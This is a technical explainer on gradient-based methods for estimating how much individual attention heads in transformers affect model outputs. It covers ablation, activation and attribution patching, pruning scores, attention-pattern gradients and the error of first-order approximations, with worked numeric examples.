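# Gradient-based estimates of an attention head's influence on a transformer's output

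## Attention heads, ablation and gradients

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in a language model, scores every token that could come next. Its attention heads, which number in the thousands in large models, carry information from one token position to another. The obvious way to learn how much one head matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. Gradient-based methods estimate that change for every head using derivatives computed in one backward pass through the network, without repeating the experiment thousands of times.

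### What a head adds

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has a set of attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores for the next token.

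Take one head, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys settle where the head reads from, and values are what it reads. To find how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ and divides it by a fixed scale factor. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The whole matrix of weights is the attention pattern. The head then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the average by one more matrix, $W_O$:

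$$o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The vector $o_i$ is the head output.

Textbooks usually write the last step differently. They stack the weighted averages from all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. They aren't. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut the large matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the product falls apart into a sum. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, as they do, the attention part of a layer is just

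$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; x_i + \sum_h o_i^h$$

with one term for each head $h$.

Removing a head means deleting its term from the sum. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this by multiplying each term by a number, the head gate, which is 1 when the head is in place and 0 when it is removed. The other heads in the same layer are unaffected, since none of them takes input from another head in that layer. Later layers are affected because they compute from the stream, which has changed.

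### Choosing what to measure

A language model outputs tens of thousands of scores, but an experiment measures a single number, called the metric. One choice is the loss, the penalty used in training, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Another is the difference between two tokens' logits, which are their raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

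*Attribution Patching*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, favours "Mary" as the next word. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything in the model that only favours names in general, or responds to English text, should raise both logits by about the same amount and so cancel out. The cancellation is imperfect because a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", and the whole difference is only about 3. Nanda therefore also runs the prompts with the names swapped and averages the results.

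He advises against using the probability of the right answer. Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so a change that recovers half of the logit difference, which is a large effect for one component, can barely change the probability.

### Removing a head, or swapping its output

Ablation means replacing an attention head's output with an uninformative value and measuring the change in the metric. People disagree about which value to use.

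Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, which is the same as setting the head gate to 0. It is the simplest option, but zero is an arbitrary choice. A head may add a nearly constant vector on every input, and later layers may depend on that constant, so zeroing the head can give them inputs unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over some set of texts instead. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text, and is usually repeated over many texts. Both methods, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. For example, if all the texts are sentences about two people and a bag, with different names, the replacement still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

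*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which runs the model on an average activation, from resample ablation, which runs it on many different activations and averages the effects. The two can give different results because the rest of the model is nonlinear. The choice of replacement can change the conclusion about a head, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists it, along with the metric and the reference distribution, among the choices that researchers often leave implicit.

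Activation patching is the more targeted experiment. It needs a pair of prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's clean prompt is the one above. His corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so that the right answer flips to "John". To patch one head:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
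3. Run the corrupted prompt again. Let everything before the head compute normally, overwrite the head's output with the stored one, and let the rest of the model continue from there.
4. Compare the metric with its value in step 2.

If patching a head's output shifts the logit difference from "John" towards "Mary", that output carried information about who gave the bag to whom. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the procedure more generally, for any component and any replacement value. Names for the procedure are inconsistent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as alternatives. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) reports many variants and little consensus on how to choose among them.

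The two prompts are deliberately similar, so that patching detects only the effects of what differs between them. Both call for a name, so a head that only helps the model to expect a name behaves the same way in both runs. Patching that head does nothing, even though it may still be essential to completing the sentence.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean output into the corrupted run, as in the steps above, finds heads that are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted output into the clean run is a form of ablation, and finds heads that the answer depends on. If two heads carry the same information and either one is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. A head's importance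 score, including a gradient estimate, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which experiment it measures or approximates.

### The slope in place of the experiment

The gradient of the metric with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the metric changes when that number changes by a tiny amount and all the other inputs to the rest of the computation stay fixed. A head's output is a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, with one rate for each entry.

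Back-propagation computes these slopes. It starts at the metric and works backward through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to combine the slopes just found for the later layers with the local rule for how one layer feeds the next. By the time it reaches the input, it has computed a slope for every activation. Engineers train networks with the same procedure, but training uses the slopes with respect to the weights, while this method uses the slopes with respect to the activations on one particular prompt.

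Given a slope, the estimate is the one from school calculus. Change in the metric is roughly gradient times change in activation:

$$\Delta m \;\approx\; \sum_k \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}\,\bigl(a_k^{\text{new}} - a_k^{\text{old}}\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the metric and $a_k$ is the $k$-th entry of the activation. For example, a head's output might have only two entries. At the output's current value, the metric rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the first entry and falls by 0.2 for each unit added to the second. If a patch would raise the first entry by 2 and the second by 1, its estimated effect on the metric is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$. This estimate doesn't require running the patched model.

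The same formula covers every experiment described so far, because they differ only in the value that replaces the head's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the average output, and activation patching uses the output from the other prompt. Removing a head with a gate changes the gate from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect is minus the slope.

A gradient-based estimate of a head's influence is first-order because it keeps only the linear term of a Taylor series. It would be exact if the metric were a linear function of the activation. In a transformer, the path from a head to the output runs through softmaxes and other nonlinear functions, so the gradient at one activation can poorly predict the effect of a large change.

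### What the estimate saves

Ablating heads one at a time takes one forward pass (one ordinary run of the model) per head. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the total as the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. For a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, that is 5,120 extra forward passes for a single prompt. The gradient method needs the ordinary forward pass and one backward pass, however many heads there are. Estimating the effects of patching heads instead of removing them takes a second forward pass, to collect activations from the other prompt. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the gradient method with patching takes about as much as four forward passes, less than a thousandth of the computation needed to test each head separately.

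For one short prompt, the saving is useful but not essential, since anyone who can run such a model can run it 5,120 times. But one prompt is weak evidence of what a head does in general. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, patching every head takes more than five million forward passes, while the gradient method takes the equivalent of about 4,000.

The gap widens again when each head is patched separately at each position. For GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family, Nanda calculates that a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 patches, and that the gradient method needs about 30,000 times less compute. He admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible experimenter would patch each head at all positions together and split up only the ones that matter. Neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, are too numerous to patch one by one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues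 (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position combinations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. They use the gradient to rank the candidates and then patch those at the top of the list. Overlooking a component is therefore worse than overrating one, because the follow-up patch corrects an overestimate, but a component ranked far down the list is never patched.

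### Where the idea came from

The gradient-based estimate is almost thirty years older than the transformer. It comes from pruning, which means cutting parts out of a network to make it smaller. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* gave each unit of a small network a coefficient, 1 for present and 0 for removed. Testing removal required a complete pass through the training data for each unit, so the paper used the derivative of the error with respect to the coefficient instead. In one test, a network had four inputs but needed only one. Actual removal scored that input at 5.36 and the derivative scored it at 0.46, but both methods identified it as the one the network needed.

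In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied this approach to individual weights. They used second derivatives instead of first derivatives because training stops near a minimum of the error, where the average first derivative is close to zero. On a digit-reading network with about 2,600 weights, their predictions were accurate for roughly the first 800 deletions, then became less accurate as interactions among the deleted weights grew. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues returned to the first derivative for image networks. It averages close to zero over many examples but can be large on any single one, so they took its absolute value before averaging. In their implementation, this was 30 times faster than estimating the second derivatives.

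Michel and colleagues applied the method to attention heads, scoring each head's importance by the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to its gate, and noted that this was equivalent to Molchanov's criterion. Nanda reached a similar formula while working on interpretability. He wanted a substitute for activation patching that needed less computation, so he multiplied the gradient by the difference between two prompts' activations and called the result attribution patching. He wrote at the time that he hadn't seen gradients used for this purpose. In 2023 Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same approximation to score the connections between components. A year later, Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, acknowledged that the pruning work had used the same expansion.

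## The scores and how they are computed

### From the gate to a dot product

The head importance score of Michel and colleagues starts from the head gate. Write $\xi_h$ for the gate on head $h$. With gates in place, the attention part of a layer is

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; x_i + \sum_h \xi_h\, o_i^h$$

and every $\xi_h$ equals 1 in the intact model. Turning one gate down from 1 to 0.99 takes away a hundredth of the head's output at every position. For a change that small, the effect on the loss $L$ is the missing piece multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the head's output. The chain rule gives

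$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_i o_i^h \cdot g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i^h}$$

where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The gradient with respect to the gate therefore needs only the head's output and the gradient on that output, and back-propagation supplies both. The head importance score is the average size of this number over a set of examples $x$:

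$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\sum_i o_i^h \cdot g_i\,\right|$$

The gradient $g_i$ has no index $h$ because it is the same for every head in a layer. The heads all add to one stream, so a small extra vector has the same effect on the loss whichever head it came from. Two heads in the same layer get different scores only if they add different vectors.

Some papers write the score differently but get the same number. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) uses the head's weighted average of values, $z_i$, before it is multiplied by $W_O$. This gives the same score because $(W_O z_i)\cdot g_i = z_i \cdot (W_O^\top g_i)$, and $W_O^\top g_i$ is the gradient on $z_i$. *Gradient-based Intra-attention Pruning on Pre-trained Language Models* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) multiplies a weight by its own gradient, using the matrix $W_O$ as the weight to score a whole head. This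 also gives the same score, because shrinking $W_O$ by one percent has the same effect as turning the gate down by one percent.

### One formula for removal and patching

The same gradient gives the first-order estimate for any replacement $r_i$ of the head output and any metric $m$. With $g_i$ now the gradient of $m$, the estimate is

$$\Delta m \;\approx\; \sum_i (r_i - o_i)\cdot g_i$$

With $r_i = 0$, the score is the negative of the gradient with respect to the gate. Taking $r_i$ from a paired prompt gives Nanda's attribution patching. He most often takes $o_i$ and $g_i$ from the corrupted run and $r_i$ from the clean run. The formula works equally well with the runs swapped, so that the gradient comes from the clean run, but the two estimates are not necessarily equal and opposite.

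Suppose a head's output at its only relevant position is $(2, -1)$ and the gradient of the loss there is $(0.3, 0.1)$. The dot product is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so removing the head should lower the loss by about 0.5, which means the head is harmful on this input. If the head's output on a paired prompt is $(1, 1)$, patching it in changes the output by $(-1, 2)$, and the estimated effect on the loss is $-0.3 + 0.2 = -0.1$. The estimated effect of patching is one fifth that of removal because most of the head's estimated contribution to the loss is the same on both prompts.

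Because the formula is linear, Nanda points out, a head's score over all positions is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. But adding the scores of heads in different layers counts some influence twice, because an early head's gradient already includes its influence through later heads.

### What the absolute value does

Suppose that on a second input the same head has output $(1, 2)$ and gradient $(-0.2, -0.1)$. The dot product is $-0.4$, so the head helps on this input, and removing it should raise the loss by 0.4. Over the two inputs, the signed average is $0.05$ and the average of the absolute values is $0.45$.

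The signed average estimates how much the mean loss would fall if the head were removed, which here is hardly at all. The average of the absolute values estimates how much the loss would typically change on one example, in either direction. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it large positive and negative contributions from different examples cancel out.

That cancellation should be nearly complete, because the average gradient on a weight is close to zero by the end of training, the same problem that led Le Cun and colleagues to use second derivatives. The gradient on the gate equals the gradient on $W_O$ multiplied by $W_O$ itself, so its signed average is also close to zero for every head, whether or not the head is useful. Weight decay and early stopping keep it from being exactly zero. So on data like the training data, a signed average of the loss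 gradient can't rank heads. The absolute average can, but it no longer estimates how much pruning a head would increase the mean loss.

Choi and colleagues justify the score differently, as part of an upper bound. They show that removing heads from one layer raises the average loss by at most the sum of those heads' importance scores, plus a term that depends on the curvature of the loss and the size of the removed outputs. In the two-input example, the score contributes $+0.45$ to the bound, while the linear estimate of the actual change is $-0.05$, so the bound can be loose. Their explicit value for the curvature term assumes that $W_O$ leads directly to the model's final scores, but a transformer usually has more layers in between.

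In interpretability work, the sign of an attribution is often the interesting part. When the metric is a logit difference, a positive attribution means that the patch pushes the model towards the right answer. On Nanda's sentences about John and Mary, some heads in GPT-2 Small push strongly away from it. Nanda ranks heads by absolute value to find every head that matters, or takes only the top positive scores to find the heads that push towards the right answer.

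### Where to take it

The equation for $I_h$ puts the absolute value around each example. Code can put it elsewhere, and then the ranking changes.

Taking the absolute value at each token position prevents contributions at different positions from cancelling. A head that contributes $+0.5$ at one position and $-0.5$ at another scores 0 per example and 1 per token. Taking the absolute value after summing over a batch of examples allows more cancellation. The two inputs above, run as one batch with an averaged loss, give a score of 0.05 instead of 0.45. For any head, the score per token is at least as large as the score per example, which is at least as large as the score per batch. The gaps differ from head to head, so the ranking of heads can change too.

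Hugging Face (2018), the company behind a widely used library of transformer models, published a script for this calculation that it partly adapted from Michel's code. The script has one gate per head, shared by every position and every example in the batch. After each batch, it adds the absolute value of the gate's stored gradient to the head's total. By default a batch holds one example, as the equation requires. But PyTorch, which the script runs on, adds each new gradient to the one already stored, and the script never clears the gates' gradients between batches. From the second example on, the script therefore takes the absolute value of a running total, so gradients with opposite signs can still cancel. For the two inputs above, the absolute values of the running totals are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3 instead of 0.45. In the opposite order they average 0.25, so the score depends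 on the order of the examples. Raising the batch size to save time also changes the score.

In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) write the equation with the absolute value around each example and explain that this keeps opposite signs from cancelling. But their procedure sums the products over all the rows in a mini-batch before taking the absolute value, so rows within a batch do cancel. They say they wrote their own implementation because Michel and colleagues released none, but Michel's paper gives the address of its code in a footnote on the first page.

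Yang and colleagues prune while the model is still training, when a pass over all the data at every step would cost too much. They score each unit on the current batch and keep a running average,

$$\bar I_t = \beta\,\bar I_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,I_t$$

where $\beta$ sets how slowly old batches fade. Here too the batch matters. Software normally returns the gradient on a weight already added up over the batch, so the absolute value comes too late to stop examples from cancelling, unless the code separates them.

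### Normalising by layer, and choosing the metric

Michel and colleagues follow Molchanov and colleagues in dividing each head's score by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the scores in its layer. This keeps the ranking of heads within a layer but can reverse the ranking of heads from different layers. Suppose the two heads in one layer score 4 and 3, and the two in another score 0.04 and 0.03. Normalising turns both pairs into 0.8 and 0.6, so the head that scored 0.04 now ranks above the one that scored 3.

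If the 12 head scores in a layer are divided by their $\ell_2$ norm, the largest is at least $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29, even if the whole layer does almost nothing. An engineer may want this, because it stops pruning from emptying a layer just because its gradients are small. For finding which heads in the model have the most influence, it is better to skip this normalisation. The Hugging Face script normalises by layer by default. It also divides the scores by the number of tokens and rescales them all to run from 0 to 1, but neither of these last two steps changes the ranking.

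The choice of metric has a larger effect on the scores. When a model chooses between two answers, with a logit difference $d$ in favour of the right one and probability $p$ on it, the loss is $-\log p$ and its slope with respect to $d$ is $-(1-p)$. On each example, the absolute gate gradient of the loss is therefore $(1-p)$ times that of the logit difference. An example with $p = 0.99$ has a weight of 0.01, and one with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.5, so the loss-based score comes mostly from examples that the model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. A head that is essential on easy examples can score near zero under the loss even if it scores highly under the logit difference.

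Yang and colleagues face a version of this problem because they train a small model to imitate a large one using two losses, one comparing the models' predictions and the other comparing their internal activations. They train the weights on both losses but compute the importance scores from the prediction loss alone, reasoning that the score should reflect a unit's effect on the model's predictions.

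### Scores that leave out the head's output

Some papers cite Michel and colleagues but compute a different score. *Pruning for Performance* (Do, Saran and colleagues, 2025) defines importance as the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, which leaves out the output itself. With the earlier gradient of $(0.3, 0.1)$, Michel and colleagues' formula gives 0.5 for a head with output $(2, -1)$, 0.005 for one with output $(0.02, -0.01)$, and 0 for one with output $(1, -3)$. The formula in *Pruning for Performance* gives all three heads the same score.

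A score based on the gradient alone cannot distinguish heads in the same layer if the code reads their outputs after multiplication by $W_O$, because the gradient there is the same for every head. Before that multiplication, the gradients differ, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its $W_O$ doesn't change what the model does, but it halves the gradient with respect to the head's weighted average of value vectors, and so halves the score. The product of output and gradient stays the same.

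Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, rank heads by gradients on their weights. For each head they take the gradients on its query, key and value matrices, measure the size of each as the root of the sum of squared entries, average over inputs, and multiply the three averages:

$$S_h = \prod_{W \in \{W_Q,\, W_K,\, W_V\}} \mathbb{E}_x \Bigl\| \nabla_{W^h}\, \|F(x)\| \Bigr\|$$

$F(x)$ is the model's output, and the metric is the output's overall size, although any other metric, including the loss, can be used. The method removes the head with the lowest score $S_h$, recomputes every score on the smaller model, and repeats.

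This score measures how sensitive the model's output is to small adjustments of the head's weights. It doesn't approximate an ablation, because the formula includes neither the head's current output nor a value to replace it with. It halves under the same harmless rescaling of the value matrix and $W_O$. When a head attends to a single token with a weight close to 1, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradients on the query and key matrices nearly vanish. The product then nearly vanishes too, however much the model relies on the token that the head copies. Explaining the size of the output is also an odd choice if the aim is accuracy, since the output can grow as easily on a wrong answer as on a right one. Whether the ranking nevertheless works for pruning is an empirical question. Recomputing after each removal is a separate idea that would suit any of the scores. Guo and Sheridan show that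 removing one head from BERT also changes the gradients on query matrices in other layers.

### Gradients on the attention pattern

A gradient can also go to the attention pattern, which shows where a head's influence comes from. Treat the entries $A_{ij}$ as free numbers and keep the values fixed. The head output is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O v_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot W_O v_j$$

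This plain gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as position $i$ reads more from position $j$.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used a gradient-based score to investigate why BERT, a Google language model that fills in hidden words in a text, attends so much to separator tokens, which mark the end of each stretch of text in its input. On 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in 128 would get about 1/64 of it.

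Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to a separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. They had found a head in layer 8 that links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. The separators didn't seem to be collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If they were, heads processing a separator should attend broadly over the passage, but more than 90% of their attention at those positions went to the separators themselves.

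Clark and colleagues computed the size of the loss gradient with respect to each attention weight in BERT. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator tokens becomes high, the gradients on those weights become very small. They conclude that attending more or less to a separator does not substantially change BERT's outputs. This fits the idea that a head attends to separators when its usual function does not apply.

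The evidence is good, though the conclusion needs a qualification. Attention weights in a row sum to one, so a head cannot attend less to the separator without attending more to something else. Moving a small weight $\delta$ from the separator to token $j$ changes the loss by about

$$\delta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{i,\text{sep}}}\right)$$

and the first of those gradients need not be small. What the measurement supports is that reading from the separator adds little that affects the loss. Redirecting that attention to a word could matter a good deal.

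Multiplying the gradient by the weight, $A_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial A_{ij}$, gives the contribution of one particular connection. Added up over the whole pattern, these products come to

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\; g_i\cdot W_O v_j = \sum_i o_i\cdot g_i$$

which is the gradient on the gate again. The head importance score is therefore also the score of the attention pattern, provided one adds up the products before taking the absolute value. Attribution patching of the pattern uses the same gradient and multiplies it by the difference between two prompts' patterns. That isolates a change in where the head reads from, because the values stay as they were.

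Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, replace the gradient at one point with an average along a path. Let $A$ stand for the patterns of all the heads in one layer, and $F(A)$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They scale the patterns by a number $\alpha$ that goes from 0 to 1, and define

$$\text{Attr}_h = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

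where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In practice they add up the gradients at 20 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and divide by 20. The reason for averaging at all is that a gradient taken only at the intact model can miss effects that appear further away.

The factor $\alpha$ applies to every head in the layer at once, so the slope of $F(\alpha A)$ as $\alpha$ rises is the sum, over all heads and entries, of weight times gradient. Integrating this slope shows that the layer's attributions add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, the effect of switching off all the layer's attention together. A head's share of that total need not equal the effect of removing that head alone.

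Suppose $F$ is the product of two gates, one for each head, so the model succeeds only if both heads are present. Removing either head lowers $F$ from 1 to 0. Along the path, both gates equal $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1, so the gradient for each head is $\alpha$ and its average is one half. The plain gradient at the intact model is 1 for each head, which equals the drop in $F$ from removing that head. To use a path to estimate the effect of removing one head, one would scale only that head's pattern.

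Hao and colleagues score a head by taking the largest entry in its matrix and averaging that over examples. A head with one connection of 0.3 therefore scores higher than a head with ten connections of 0.1 each, even though the second head's connections total 1.0. Entries that lower the probability of the correct label affect an example's result only if every entry lowers it. The matrix is more informative than the score. In one example, from a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the separator had large attention weights but small attributions. The strongest attributions linked "don't" in one sentence with "I know" in the other. This is a single example, but it agrees with what Clark and colleagues had found using the plain gradient.

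### Entropy and confidence

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one row of the pattern, with weights $p_j$, it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

which is 0 when one token gets all the attention and highest when every token gets the same. Clark and colleagues found that some BERT heads, especially in the lower layers, put at most a tenth of their attention on any one word, so that their output is roughly an average over the sentence. Confidence looks only at the top of the distribution. Serianni and Kalita (2023), in *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*, define one version, softmax confidence, as the largest attention weight, averaged over inputs.

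Pruning methods conventionally treat low attention entropy or high confidence as a sign that a head is important. Neither measure uses the metric or the value vectors, so a head can score as important when it attends sharply to a token but copies almost nothing from it, as happens with BERT's separator tokens.

Choi and colleagues see the opposite gap in the head importance score, which cannot distinguish a focused head from a diffuse one if their outputs are alike. They rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and combine them as

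$$\alpha\, \hat I_h + (1-\alpha)(1 - \hat H_h)$$

with the weight $\alpha$ tuned separately for each task and each level of pruning. For predicting what removal does on a given input, the gap isn't a defect, because the rest of the model receives only the output. Their argument for adding entropy concerns how a pruned model will do on new inputs. The rescaling is fragile too. If one head scores 10 and all the others lie between 0 and 1, the others end up squeezed into the bottom tenth of the scale, and entropy decides their order.

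The gradient of the output with respect to a head's attention entropy has no definite value unless we specify how the attention weights change with the entropy. The entropy alone doesn't determine the output, because different weights can have the same entropy. For example, $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.5, 0.25)$ have the same entropy but put the most weight on different tokens. The gradient with respect to the gate doesn't have this problem, because the gate fixes the head's contribution completely.

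One reasonable path sharpens or flattens the existing distribution. Let $s_j$ be the attention scores before the softmax, and set $p = \text{softmax}(t\,s)$, with $t = 1$ in the intact model. Raising $t$ concentrates attention on the tokens that already have the highest scores. What follows is a derivation from the definition of the softmax, and not a score taken from the pruning papers. Differentiating the softmax gives

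$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} = p_j\,(s_j - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_k p_k s_k$$

Let $g_j$ now be the metric's gradient on the attention weight $p_j$. The metric changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \sum_j g_j\, p_j\,(s_j - \bar s) = \text{Cov}(g, s)$$

where the covariance weights each token by its attention. For the entropy, use $\log p_j = t s_j - \log Z$, with $Z$ the softmax total. The changes $dp_j/dt$ sum to zero, so all the constant terms drop out, leaving

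$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_j \frac{dp_j}{dt}\, \log p_j = -t\,\text{Var}(s)$$

Dividing one rate by the other at $t = 1$ gives the slope of the metric against entropy:

$$\frac{dm}{dH} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(g, s)}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

If the tokens with high attention scores also raise the metric, the covariance is positive and spreading attention more widely lowers the metric. When all the scores are equal, attention is already uniform and scaling the scores does not change it. The variance is then zero, so the formula is undefined. The effect of changing confidence is computed along the same path, with the rate of change of confidence, $p_{\max}(s_{\max} - \bar s)$, replacing $-\text{Var}(s)$ in the denominator.

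Other paths can give different slopes, even for the same head, input and rise in entropy. Suppose the attention weights are $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ and the metric's gradient with respect to them is $(0, 1, -1)$. Flattening the distribution moves equal amounts of attention from the first token to the second and third, so their effects cancel and the slope is 0. Moving attention from the first token to the second alone also raises the entropy, but the metric rises by $1/\ln 2$, about 1.44, per unit of entropy. Moving it to the third token alone gives a slope of about $-1.44$.

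A full pattern has one row, and so one entropy, per position. If a single $t$ scales every row, the slope against the total entropy is minus the sum of the covariances divided by the sum of the variances. Scaling each row separately would be another possible path.

Choi and colleagues avoid choosing a path by differentiating the entropy directly with respect to each attention weight. They compare this gradient with the gradient of the importance score, after subtracting the mean from each, and report that the two are perpendicular on average. They argue from this that importance and entropy carry complementary information. Their comparison is, up to a sign and a constant factor, the covariance between $g$ and $s$ with every token weighted equally. However, their proof assumes that the two gradients are uncorrelated across examples and that their averages are perpendicular, which together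 are equivalent to the conclusion, so whether the conclusion holds in a given model still has to be measured.

### The calculation, step by step

To compute head importance scores for pruning:

1. Give every head a gate with the value 1, and have the software track gradients on the gates.
2. Run one example through the model and compute the loss.
3. Back-propagate, and read off the gradient on each gate.
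4. Add its absolute value to the head's running total, and clear the gradients.
5. After the last example, divide each total by the number of examples, and normalise by layer if the aim is to keep the layers balanced.
6. Remove the heads with the lowest scores. If many heads are to go, remove a few at a time and start again from step 2 with the gates of the removed heads at 0.

For attribution patching:

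1. Run the replacement prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the other prompt, again storing every head's output, and compute the metric.
3. Back-propagate from the metric to the head outputs of this second run.
4. For each head and position, subtract the second run's output from the first run's, and take the dot product with the gradient.
5. Add up over positions, unless the position is of interest, and average over prompt pairs.

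Storing the weighted averages $z_i$ instead of the full head outputs saves memory and gives the same dot products. In BERT-base, which has 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers in the residual stream, this takes 64 numbers per head and position instead of 768.

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, scoring BERT's 144 heads with gradients on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of 3,000 forward passes. Ablating each head separately on the same examples takes 144,000. Hao and colleagues' method computes 20 gradients for each of the 12 layers, which can require up to 240 backward passes per example. Many of these can run in parallel, and Hao and colleagues report a time of about one second for an input of 128 tokens.

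Rescoring the remaining heads as others are removed multiplies the compute required. By default, the Hugging Face script masks a tenth of the heads at a time and rescores the rest, so masking all of BERT's heads takes about ten rounds, or 30,000 forward passes for 1,000 examples. Guo and Sheridan rescore after every single head, which takes 144 rounds and 432,000 forward passes, three times the compute of ablating each head once in the intact model. Ablation that tried every remaining head before each removal would take more than ten million forward passes.

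## Why a gradient can misjudge the effect of removing a head

Removing a head moves its gate from 1 to 0. The basic gradient estimate uses the metric's slope at one point, usually the intact model, but that slope can change substantially as the gate moves.

### The exact error

Write $m(\xi)$ for the metric as a function of one head's gate, with the input and the rest of the model fixed. Taylor's theorem gives

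$$m(0) - m(1) = -m'(1) + \tfrac12\, m''(1) + \text{remainder}$$

The gradient estimate is $-m'(1)$. The second derivative $m''(1)$ is the rate at which the slope changes, and the remainder contains all the higher-order terms.

A gradient can overestimate the effect of removing a head that supplies the information for both the query and the key behind a later head's attention score. Setting the earlier head's gate to $\xi$ multiplies the score by $\xi^2$. If the metric is that score and equals 1 in the intact model, removing the earlier head changes it by $-1$. The slope at $\xi = 1$ is 2, so the gradient estimate is $-2$, twice the true effect. The second derivative is also 2, and adding half of it gives the exact change, $-2 + 1 = -1$, because a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

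For any replacement of the head output, write $\delta$ for the change $r - o$ at all positions together, and $g$ for the gradient. The error is

$$\bigl[m(o+\delta) - m(o)\bigr] - g\cdot\delta \;=\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top(\nabla^2 m)\,\delta + \Phi$$

Here $\nabla^2 m$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each entry of the output. Multiplying it by $\delta$ on both sides gives the curvature of the metric in the direction of the change. $\Phi$ is the remainder.

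Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the remainder satisfies $|\Phi| \le \Lambda\|\delta\|^3/6$ if the Hessian changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance along the straight line from $o$ to $o + \delta$. Halving $\delta$ divides the second-order term by four and this bound by eight. Patching between two similar prompts usually changes a head's output only a little, so the gradient should estimate the effect of patching more accurately than the effect of removing the whole output.

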